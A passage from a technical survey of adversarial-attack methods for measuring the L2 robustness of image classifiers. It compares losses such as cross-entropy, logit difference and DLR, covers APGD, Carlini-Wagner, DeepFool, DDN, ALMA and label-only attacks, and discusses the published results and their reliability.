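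Cross-entropy has a second flaw that better arithmetic can't fix. It rises as the probability of the true class falls, whether or not another class overtakes it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Difference Maximization*, give an example with two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30% and its nearest rival 20%, so the label is still right. In the second, the true class has 35% and a rival has 57%, so the label is wrong. Yet cross-entropy is higher for the first (1.196) than for the second (1.057). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a two-dimensional case, with a limit of 0.8, in which even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would fail, because the perturbation it finds leaves the label correct while another of the same size changes it.

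### Losses built from logits

Carlini and Wagner's loss compares the true class directly with its strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{LD}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y .$$

This logit difference is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Its gradient has no probabilities in it, so confidence doesn't make it vanish. It does grow and shrink with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could in principle still cause numerical trouble. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale by dividing by another difference:

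$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0.

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead subtract the true class's probability from the highest probability of any other class. This loss did better than others in their L-infinity tests, but its gradient vanishes on very confident models, just as cross-entropy's does.

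In the table below, the first class is the true one.

| Loss | Logits 2, 1, 0 (right label) | Logits 200, 100, 0 (right label) | Logits 1.4, 1.5, 0.1 (wrong label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Logit difference | −1 | −100 | 0.1 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.07 |
| Probability difference | −0.42 | −1.00 | 0.04 |

DLR needs at least three classes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) encountered this problem with two-class models that decide whether a voter has marked a ballot. These models had zero gradients even without an added defence. To handle two classes, the paper kept only the numerator of DLR, which is again the logit difference.

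An attacker can also aim at one chosen class t. The targeted form of DLR is

$$\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})},$$

and the evaluator runs the attack once for each of several targets, usually the wrong classes that score highest on the original image.

Another approach keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits first. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, divide the logits by the gap between the top two and multiply them by a factor t, recomputed at every step to minimize floating-point error. They tested this on five CIFAR-10 models at an L2 limit of 0.5, using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and the cosine schedule above. On every model, the robust accuracy was within 0.07 percentage points of AutoAttack's, which takes at least 4,900 iterations to compute. Plain cross-entropy gave robust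 accuracy 0.12 to 1.18 points above AutoAttack's. The logit difference and DLR gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on three models and higher on two.

The rescaling clearly helped, but using theory to choose t made almost no difference on these models. An older version that fixes t at 1 gave results within 0.01 points of the new version's. Rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class, so floating-point error may not fully explain the improvement.

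### APGD

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced together with DLR, sets its own step size. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations, N. Write η for the current step size, $x_k$ for the image after k iterations, $g_k$ for the gradient there, and P for the operation that scales the perturbation back to the ball and keeps pixel values valid. Each iteration computes

$$q=P\!\left(x_k+\eta\frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_2}\right),\qquad x_{k+1}=P\big(x_k+0.75\,(q-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\big).$$

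The point q is where ordinary PGD would go. APGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. This momentum term keeps the very long early steps from changing direction too abruptly. The first iteration has no previous move, so it is an ordinary PGD step. Carlini and Wagner had warned that clipping can interfere with momentum, because it changes the point from which the next update starts.

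The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the ball. In the two-pixel example that is a step of 1.0, which reaches (0.3, 0.4) immediately. APGD then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. For N = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

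- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. At a limit of 0.5, halving at each of the first seven checkpoints would reduce the step size from 1.0 to about 0.008. Because the checkpoints depend on N, the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run are not equivalent to a 100-iteration run. The longer run cannot shorten its steps until it has completed 220 iterations.

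### APGD against PGD on L2 models

In 2020, Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts. Six of the models were trained against L2 perturbations, five for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.5 and one for ImageNet at 3. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The last column comes from a separate test with nine targets and 100 iterations per target.

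| Model | PGD, cross-entropy (six versions) | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit difference | APGD, DLR | APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (first) | 74.60–74.81 | 74.65 | 74.49 | 74.94 | 72.91 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (second) | 69.58–69.69 | 69.60 | 70.06 | 70.20 | 69.24 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 68.55–68.64 | 68.53 | 68.71 | 68.95 | 67.68 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 66.58–66.63 | 66.57 | 66.99 | 67.02 | 66.44 |
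| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 66.21–66.29 | 66.19 | 66.54 | 66.53 | 66.09 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 31.5–31.9 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 28.3 |

APGD's automatic step size brought almost no gain here. Across the six models and three untargeted losses, APGD beat the best version of PGD six times, tied seven times and lost five times. The two never differed by more than 0.05 percentage points, or five images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Targeting particular classes made a much larger difference, lowering robust accuracy by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points compared with untargeted DLR, though the targeted attack also had 900 iterations per image, compared with 500 for untargeted DLR.

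These six models may be easy to attack, since even a badly chosen step size barely weakened the attack. Among the 43 models trained against L-infinity perturbations, some had gradients that misled the attack, and the step size could change the result by 10 points or more. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models. The main reason to prefer APGD for L2 tests as well is that evaluators don't know in advance which kind of model they are testing.

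Doldo and colleagues reported in 2025 that PGD with a fixed step beat APGD on five of seven CIFAR models under L-infinity limits. At least one of their APGD results is doubtful. For a model that both papers tested, they report a robust accuracy of 69.35% under APGD with cross-entropy, while Croce and Hein got 61.47%. The two papers' PGD figures for that model almost agree, so the gap most likely comes from a difference in how Doldo and colleagues ran APGD.

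APGD is still the core of AutoAttack, which runs it once with cross-entropy and once with targeted DLR. Scionis and colleagues have since matched or beaten AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models in L2 tests using other attack combinations. They used at most 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

### Sequential Difference Maximization

Liu and colleagues address the second flaw of cross-entropy by changing the loss as the attack proceeds. Their method, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), divides a run into cycles, each cycle into five stages, and each stage into PGD steps. A run of 1,000 steps has five cycles, with 40 steps in each stage.

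The first stage only lowers the true class's probability. The later stages try to raise the strongest wrong class, partly by taking probability away from the classes ranked below it. While the image still has its correct label, the loss in stage n is

$$\frac{p_{\text{top}}-p_y}{p_{\text{top}}-p_{(n)}+10^{-10}},$$

where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the highest probability of any wrong class and $p_{(n)}$ is the n-th highest probability overall. The numerator is negative, so a larger denominator raises the loss, and the attack can enlarge the denominator by pushing $p_{(n)}$ down. In stage 2, $p_{(n)}$ is $p_{\text{top}}$ itself, so the loss is just the probability difference times a huge constant. Each stage starts from the result of the one before.

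Liu and colleagues tested SDM on networks trained with several variants of adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data. The L2 tests used a limit of 1.0, a step size of 0.2 and 1,000 steps in total, which APGD divided among five restarts. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for four of the variants, calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Training method | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | SDM | AutoAttack |
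|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 40.37 | 47.69 | 39.55 | 37.49 | 35.95 | 36.70 |
| MART | 40.98 | 51.65 | 39.64 | 36.13 | 34.11 | 33.78 |
| HAT | 25.05 | 25.92 | 24.88 | 25.78 | 24.18 | 24.36 |
| LOAT | 26.84 | 32.60 | 25.10 | 26.01 | 23.65 | 23.91 |

SDM beat the better version of APGD by 0.7 to 2.0 points on each model, and by 1.0 to 1.4 points on the same four methods for CIFAR-100. It also did slightly better than AutoAttack on three of the four CIFAR-10 models. Replacing APGD with SDM in AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by another 1.3 to 1.9 points, so standard AutoAttack had missed some adversarial examples on these networks.

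The size of SDM's lead should be treated with caution. Both versions of APGD were untargeted, and in the 2020 tests targeting alone improved the attack by about as much as SDM's lead here. The figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack also look too weak. On Croce and Hein's L2 models, results with the logit difference and DLR never differed by more than half a point, but here Carlini and Wagner's attack trails APGD with DLR by over 10 points on two models, probably because of its settings. The networks were trained against L-infinity perturbations and tested at twice the customary L2 limit of 0.5, so the results may not carry over to L2-trained models at that limit.

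The published pseudocode for SDM gives only the L-infinity update and has no step that clips pixels to the valid range. SDM's gradients can also vanish on an extremely confident model because its losses use probabilities.

### Stopping early

Under any norm, PGD can stop as soon as the model misclassifies the image, because further steps can't change whether the image counts as a failure at that limit. Stopping early saves a great deal of time on weak models. In Doldo and colleagues' tests on 12 models, all under L-infinity limits, the median successful attack took two or three steps out of a possible 1,000.

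PGD uses the most computation on images for which it fails to fool the model. For these, Doldo and colleagues stop PGD when it returns to a perturbation it has already visited. With a fixed step size, no momentum and a model that always gives the same output for the same input, the next perturbation depends only on the current one. Once PGD repeats a perturbation, it will therefore keep cycling through the same perturbations, none of which has fooled the model. To detect repeats, the program stores a short hash of each perturbation and checks the hash of each new one against the list.

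Stopping at the first repeat gave exactly the same robust accuracy as the full 1,000 steps on all 12 models. It cut iterations by about 90% or more on eight of them, but on two others, both for CIFAR-100, it cut them by less than 2%.

Doldo and colleagues did not test L2 attacks. The argument about loops also holds for L2 PGD, but exact repeats are probably rarer. Under L-infinity, each step changes every value by plus or minus the step size (or by zero), so the attack often returns to exactly the same perturbation, especially at the edge of the allowed region. An L2 step depends on the exact size of every gradient entry, so nearly identical perturbations will usually still differ slightly. The two-pixel attack does repeat, at its fourth step, but only because its gradient never changes direction. An evaluator could stop when two perturbations are very close, but would risk missing a later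 success. APGD can't use the method in either norm, because its next step also depends on the previous one and on a changing step size.

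## Finding the smallest perturbation: Carlini and Wagner's attack and its successors

Each run of PGD uses one perturbation limit and gives one point on the robustness curve. A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, so one run gives the whole curve. When Matyasko and Chau (2021) compared attacks at five limits in *PDPGD*, they had to run PGD five times but each minimum-distance attack only once.

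Searching for the smallest perturbation is harder than PGD's problem, where rescaling δ is enough to satisfy the constraint on its norm. Here the perturbation must change the label, and no simple operation moves an image to the nearest point with a different label. The attacks in this section differ mainly in how they handle this constraint.

### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the label constraint with a penalty. They minimised a weighted sum of the squared norm of δ and the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class. Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of a penalty but changed the loss, the optimiser and the treatment of pixel limits. Their attack minimises

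$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f=\max\!\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t,\;-\kappa\Big),$$

where t is the target class, and c and κ are constants. For an untargeted attack, the inner difference becomes $z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i$, the logit difference with its sign reversed.

The constant κ sets how large a lead the wrong class must have. With κ = 0, f is zero as soon as the label is wrong, and then only the size of δ matters. With κ = 5, the attack continues until the wrong class leads by 5, which makes the perturbation larger than necessary. A robustness test should therefore use κ = 0. Carlini and Wagner raised κ as high as 40 to make adversarial examples that would also fool a second model.

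Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin as f after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random MNIST cases. With random target classes, the logit margin and cross-entropy always succeeded, at mean distances of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Three losses built from probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases. They attribute the differences to using a single weight c for the whole search, when some losses are almost flat near the original image but steep near the boundary. For one loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search was about half a million times too large at the end.

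To keep pixels valid, the attack searches over a new variable w instead of δ:

$$x+\delta=\tfrac12\,(\tanh w+1).$$

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives pixel values between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998. The optimiser can move w freely, and no clipping disturbs its momentum. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so the code has to adjust the scale slightly.

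The tanh substitution was not essential. In the same tests, clipping after every step gave a mean distance of 3.41, compared with 3.47 for tanh. Clipping inside the objective was worse, at 4.11, because a pixel pushed well past the valid range has a zero gradient and can get stuck there.

### What the constant c does

The two-pixel linear classifier with w = (3, 4) shows why c matters. (This w is the weight vector, not the tanh variable.) Its score on the original image is 2.5 and the norm of w is 5, so moving a distance r in the best direction lowers the score to 2.5 − 5r. The boundary is at r = 0.5. With κ = 0, the objective is

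$$r^2+c\cdot\max(2.5-5r,\,0).$$

Consider a linear classifier whose score for the correct class is 2.5 − 5r after a perturbation of L2 size r in the most effective direction. The score reaches zero at the decision boundary, r = 0.5. Up to that point, Carlini and Wagner's attack minimizes r² + c(2.5 − 5r), which has slope 2r − 5c. If c is 0.1, the slope reaches zero at r = 0.25, where the score is still 1.25, so the attack fails. If c is 0.2 or more, the minimum is exactly at the boundary. For any linear classifier with weight vector w, c must be at least 2d/‖w‖, where d is the distance to the boundary.

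A much larger c leaves the lowest point of this objective where it is but makes it harder to reach. With c = 15 and plain gradient descent at a step size of 0.01, the first step goes from 0 to 0.75, far beyond the boundary. The penalty is then zero, and each further step shortens the perturbation by only 2%. Ten steps later the distance is still 0.61, so an attack that stopped there would overestimate the minimum by 22%. On a deep network, a large c also sends the early steps in the direction where f falls fastest, which may lead to a distant part of the boundary.

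On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. They found that the smallest c that works is usually a good choice. In 70% of cases it gave a perturbation within 5% of the size obtained with the best c, and in 98% of cases within 30%. They look for this c by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success.

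For each case in their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran the Adam optimiser for 10,000 iterations on each, a total of 200,000 iterations. Much of this was a safety margin, because Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time.

When rounding to 8 bits made an attack fail, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again. This repair succeeded every time.

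### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains two networks with the same architecture. The first trains with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T. The second trains at the same temperature, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. After training, the second network runs with T = 1.

The second network learns to produce logits about T times larger than usual. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. At that scale, the gradient of cross-entropy usually vanishes, so earlier attacks that relied on it made no progress. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logit margin instead, so larger logits only require a smaller c, which the binary search can find.

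The new attack never failed, and the table gives its mean L2 distances.

| Target class | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value, which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distances roughly doubled. But the defence had seemed to stop 99.5% of attacks, and a distance of 0.36 is still below the customary limit of 0.5. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As the temperature rose, an older attack succeeded less often, while the distance the new attack found hardly changed (correlation −0.05). Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail more often without making the networks more robust.

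In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already broken the defence by modifying a standard attack. They shrank the logits before the softmax and made two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

### Too few steps

Evaluators may run Carlini and Wagner's attack for fewer iterations if it is too slow. In the paper that introduced DDN, Rony and colleagues measured how much this increases the measured distance on ordinary networks. They retuned the learning rate and c for the short runs, so the comparison favors those runs. The table gives mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

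| Values of c × iterations for each | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 25 | 1.74 | 0.192 | 1.58 |
| 1 × 100 | 1.59 | 0.173 | 0.99 |
| 9 × 10,000 | 1.40 | 0.154 | 0.47 |

On ImageNet, the shortest search more than tripled the distance but still had a 100% success rate, so this error can't be detected from the success rate. Using a fixed c is risky because the best value varies widely. On MNIST, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained models often needed larger values.

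More iterations don't always help. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) ran the attack on four MNIST models and got an average success rate of 40.19% with 1,000 iterations for each c and 40.20% with 10,000. These averages are geometric means, so one very low rate pulls them down sharply. On a model trained for provable L-infinity robustness, the success rate was about 3%, although other attacks could fool that model.

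### DeepFool: repeated linearisation

DeepFool avoids the constant c by applying the distance formula for a linear classifier at every step, using gradients in place of the weights. It moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary with a wrong class and repeats until the label changes.

When the boundary is curved, DeepFool can stop too far from the original image. Suppose an image has two black pixels, a perturbation raises them by a and b, and the label changes when the score 1 − a(1 + b) falls below zero. At the original image the score is 1 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves by (1, 0) and lands on the boundary at a distance of 1. The nearest boundary point is about (0.72, 0.38), at a distance of 0.82. At (1, 0) the gradient is (−1, −1), so raising b would now lower the score as well, but DeepFool stops once it crosses the boundary.

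In Matyasko and Chau's tests, DeepFool took 13 seconds to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 15,230 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's attack. DeepFool can also find smaller perturbations on ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the DDN paper reports a mean distance of 0.38 for DeepFool and 0.47 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, though DeepFool failed on 1.5% of images.

DeepFool can greatly overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained models. Rony and colleagues used it to test Madry and colleagues' MNIST model at an L2 limit of 1.5 and measured a robust accuracy of 93.1%. When they instead used the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks had found for each image, the accuracy fell to 67.3%. For the CIFAR-10 model at a limit of 0.5, the figures were 64.7% and 56.1%.

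DeepFool's failures also distort averages. On an ordinary MNIST network, it succeeded on 75.4% of images, with a mean distance of 1.97 on those images. The median over all images, counting each failure as a very large distance, was 2.29. A mean over successes leaves out the images on which the attack failed, so it can make a weak attack look better than it is.

### DDN and FMN: adjusting the radius

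Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) works like PGD with an L2 radius that changes at every iteration. It takes a step along the normalised gradient of cross-entropy, rescales the perturbation to the current radius, and clips the pixels. PGD rescales a perturbation only when it is too long, whereas DDN also lengthens one that is too short.

At each step, DDN adjusts the radius based only on whether the current image is adversarial, multiplying it by 1 − γ if it is and by 1 + γ if it isn't. With γ = 5% and a starting radius of 1.0, two successes reduce the radius to 0.95 and then 0.9025. A failure then raises it to about 0.948. At the end, DDN returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it has found.

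A success and a failure together multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the radius drifts slowly downwards as it moves back and forth across the boundary. This drift lets DDN locate the boundary more finely than its 5% steps suggest. Rony and colleagues chose 5% so that 100 iterations would be enough to reach even tiny distances. A hundred successes in a row shrink the radius from 1.0 to about 0.006, or 1.5/255, which is close to the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

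The table gives the DDN paper's 2018 results for untargeted attacks on ordinary networks, using 1,000 images. Carlini and Wagner's attack used nine values of c and up to 10,000 iterations for each, but it often stopped early.

| Data set | Attack | Median L2 | Gradients per image | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 1.412 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 iterations | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 seconds |
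| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.434 | 1,000 | 15 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.145 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 iterations | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 0.132 | 1,000 | 48 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 0.398 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 iterations | 0.323 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 0.319 | 1,000 | 99 minutes |

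DDN was slightly worse on MNIST and better on the other two data sets, with a small fraction of the computation. But its lead on ImageNet may not be real. Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean distance of 0.32 on the same architecture, Inception v3, by attacking 100 random wrong classes and keeping the closest result. In the DDN paper, the mean was 0.47 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.36 for DDN with 1,000 iterations. The images differed, but the gap between 0.32 and 0.47 suggests that the untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack could have found much smaller perturbations.

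Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, extends DDN to other norms and uses the logit difference instead of cross-entropy. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the radius with an estimate like DeepFool's, dividing the remaining logit gap by the gradient's norm and adding the result to the current size of δ. On the linear classifier above, this immediately gives the correct radius of 0.5. After the first success, FMN shrinks and grows the radius as DDN does, but with a factor γ that falls during the run, so the adjustments become finer.

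### ALMA and PDGD: adjusting the penalty

Carlini and Wagner's attack completes an optimisation before it changes the penalty's weight, c. Two later attacks keep the penalty but update its weight at every iteration.

The Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA) comes from the 2020 paper by Rony and colleagues. It measures progress with d, which is the DLR loss with its sign reversed, so d is positive while the label is right. ALMA minimises the distance plus a penalty P, where

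$$P=\begin{cases}\mu d+\mu\rho d^2+\tfrac16\rho^2d^3 & \text{if } d\ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\mu d}{1-\rho d} & \text{if } d<0.\end{cases}$$

At each iteration, the weight μ moves part of the way towards the slope of P at the current d. Suppose the first class is the true one, μ and ρ are both 1, and μ moves a tenth of the way. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give d = 0.5 and a slope of 2.125, so μ rises to 1.11. Logits of 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1 instead give d = −0.07 and a slope of 0.87, so μ falls to 0.99. The penalty therefore grows while the attack is failing and shrinks once it succeeds. Every ten iterations, ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it still has no adversarial example and d has stopped improving.

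Moving μ only part of the way keeps it from jumping to very high values, where the penalty would far outweigh the distance. On one MNIST image, gradual updates reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

The next table gives median L2 distances from the ALMA paper, averaged by geometric mean over four models for MNIST and three for each of the other data sets. The last row uses targeted APGD with a binary search over ε.

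| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Queries per image, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | none (40% success) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 15,950 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| FMN, 1,000 iterations | 1.77 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 2,000 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 2,000 |
| APGD with search | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 10,666 |

ALMA found an adversarial example for every image, and its perturbations were the smallest or close to the smallest on all three data sets. APGD matched it on CIFAR-10 but needed five times as much computation. DDN had beaten Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 in its own paper but was slightly behind it in this comparison, so small differences between these attacks depend on the models and settings.

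Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), from Matyasko and Chau, uses a simpler update. It minimises

$$\lambda_1\|\delta\|_2+\lambda_2\log(1+e^{m}),\qquad m=z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i,$$

where the two weights add up to 1. After each iteration, it raises λ₂ if the label is still right and lowers it if the label is wrong. Matyasko and Chau describe this as a game between two players, one choosing δ and the other choosing the weights. The smooth loss guides δ, but the weights respond to the actual label, so an error in the smooth loss doesn't feed into them.

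On CIFAR-10, PDGD with ten restarts reduced robust accuracy, averaged over three models and five L2 limits, to 36.1%, compared with 37.8% for DDN and 37.5% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. However, DDN was run only once and took 165 seconds, while PDGD took 1,157. Restricted ImageNet gives a fairer comparison, because PDGD also had a single start. It reduced accuracy to 32.1% in 5,127 seconds, and DDN reduced it to 32.9% in 3,703 seconds.

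### Following the boundary

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts at an image, usually far from the original, that the model already labels differently. It then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It is based on an earlier attack that uses only the model's labels, but this version uses gradients to find the boundary's direction.

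In the paper's tests, the starting image was the closest sample with a different label. A binary search of up to ten steps along the line between the two images finds a point near the boundary. The attack then computes the gradient of the logit difference there. This gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it defines a flat approximation of it. Each step minimises the distance to the original image under three conditions:

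- The new point lies on the flat approximation.
- All pixel values stay between 0 and 1.
- The step is no longer than a set radius, within which the approximation should be accurate.

In the two-pixel example, DeepFool stopped at (1, 0), where the boundary runs in the direction (−1, 1). A step of 0.3 in that direction leads to (0.79, 0.21) and reduces the distance from 1 to 0.82. Because the boundary curves, the score at the new point is 0.045, just on the correct side, so the next step includes a small correction back to the boundary.

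Staying near the boundary helps when gradients are uninformative around the original image. On Madry and colleagues' MNIST model, trained against L-infinity perturbations, Brendel and colleagues' attack had a median L2 distance of 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Brendel and colleagues tried up to 96 settings for Carlini and Wagner's attack, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain its larger distance. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 model, the three medians were almost equal, at 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75.

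Others have had trouble reproducing these results. Matyasko and Chau found the attack slightly weaker than both DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10. In the ALMA tests, the official code kept crashing. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) traced a crash in the original code to batches in which some starting images did not fool the model. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the version in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 38% of images under L2. An evaluator who uses this attack should check that the model misclassifies every starting image.

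### Choosing an attack, and searching over ε

A minimum-distance attack is better when the evaluator wants the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, has no agreed limit, or expects the ranking of two models to change with ε. PGD suits a test at one limit because it uses all its steps at that limit and can stop at the first success. To test a few limits with PGD, the evaluator can work up from the smallest, skipping images that have already been misclassified, as Matyasko and Chau did in their timings.

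Even at a single limit, a minimum-distance attack can be stronger than PGD. On Matyasko and Chau's MNIST models, PGD with 100 restarts gave an average robust accuracy of 45.7%, while PDGD with ten restarts gave 33.9%. In the worst case, PGD's figure for one model and limit was 66 points too high. On CIFAR-10, the two averages were within a point of each other. A minimum-distance attack is therefore a useful check on PGD, especially for models trained against a different norm.

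A search over ε turns PGD or APGD into a minimum-distance attack. Cinà and colleagues start at an L2 limit of 1 and double it after a failure or halve it after a success, until they have one limit that fails and a larger one that succeeds. They then test the midpoint repeatedly, keeping the half that contains the change. If PGD can fool the model on an image at any limit above 0.7, the search goes as follows:

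| Run | Limit | Result | Smallest perturbation lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | success | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | failure | 0.5 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | success | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | failure | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.6875 | failure | 0.6875 and 0.75 |

After ten runs, the interval is only 0.002 wide. Cinà and colleagues use ten runs within a total of 2,000 queries, which leaves about 100 iterations per run.

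The search assumes that no smaller perturbation exists whenever PGD fails, but PGD may have missed one. If PGD had failed at 0.75 in the third run, the search would have continued between 0.75 and 1 and never tested 0.7. Running each attack for longer or from several starting points makes such misses less likely. Each image also needs its own limit, but of the six attack libraries that Cinà and colleagues examined, only AdvLib lets a fixed-limit attack use a different ε for each image in a batch.

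## Attacks that see only scores or labels

All the attacks described so far use the model's gradients. Score-based and decision-based (or label-only) attacks need many more queries because they must find by trial and error the information that a gradient attack gets from a single backward pass.

One reason to run these attacks is that they use only the access an outsider has. Someone attacking an online image-recognition service can submit pictures and read the answers but can't download the weights. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Brunner (2022) successfully attacked popular cloud services with this limited access.

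In a robustness test, attacks that use only scores or labels are most useful as a check on gradient attacks. A network's gradients can be zero or misleading without moving the points where its label changes, and an attack can still find those points by trying images.

### Square Attack: searching with scores

Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient by moving the image slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction and comparing the scores. This gives the slope along that direction for two queries, and averaging over many directions approximates the gradient. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) point out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that such estimates are easy to disrupt. Random elements such as dropout add noise to them, and if the scores barely change around the image, the estimates fail just as the gradients themselves do.

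Square Attack is the only member of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients. It changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if it improves the attack's score, without estimating gradients. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for the L-infinity norm. Under that norm, every value in the square can move to the limit regardless of the rest of the image.

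An L2 limit applies to the whole perturbation, so each step of the L2 version picks two square windows, clears the perturbation from one, and gives the other the freed budget plus any unused part of the limit. Squared norms of non-overlapping windows add up, so clearing a window with norm 0.4 lets another grow from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing the total. The attack keeps the new image if the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, and otherwise undoes the step. The windows get smaller during the run, so the changes go from coarse to fine.

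Scores carry much more information than labels. On a ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues' own score-based attack did better than a label-only attack with ten times as many queries, though neither had to stay within an L2 limit.

### The boundary attack

Near the original image, the label is right everywhere, so small trial changes give a label-only attack no information. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's boundary attack therefore starts far away, at an image that the model already misclassifies, and works its way back:

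1. Start from an image of random pixel values that the model mislabels. (Other starting images also work.)
2. Take a small random step sideways, adjusted so that the distance to the original stays the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous one. Then repeat.

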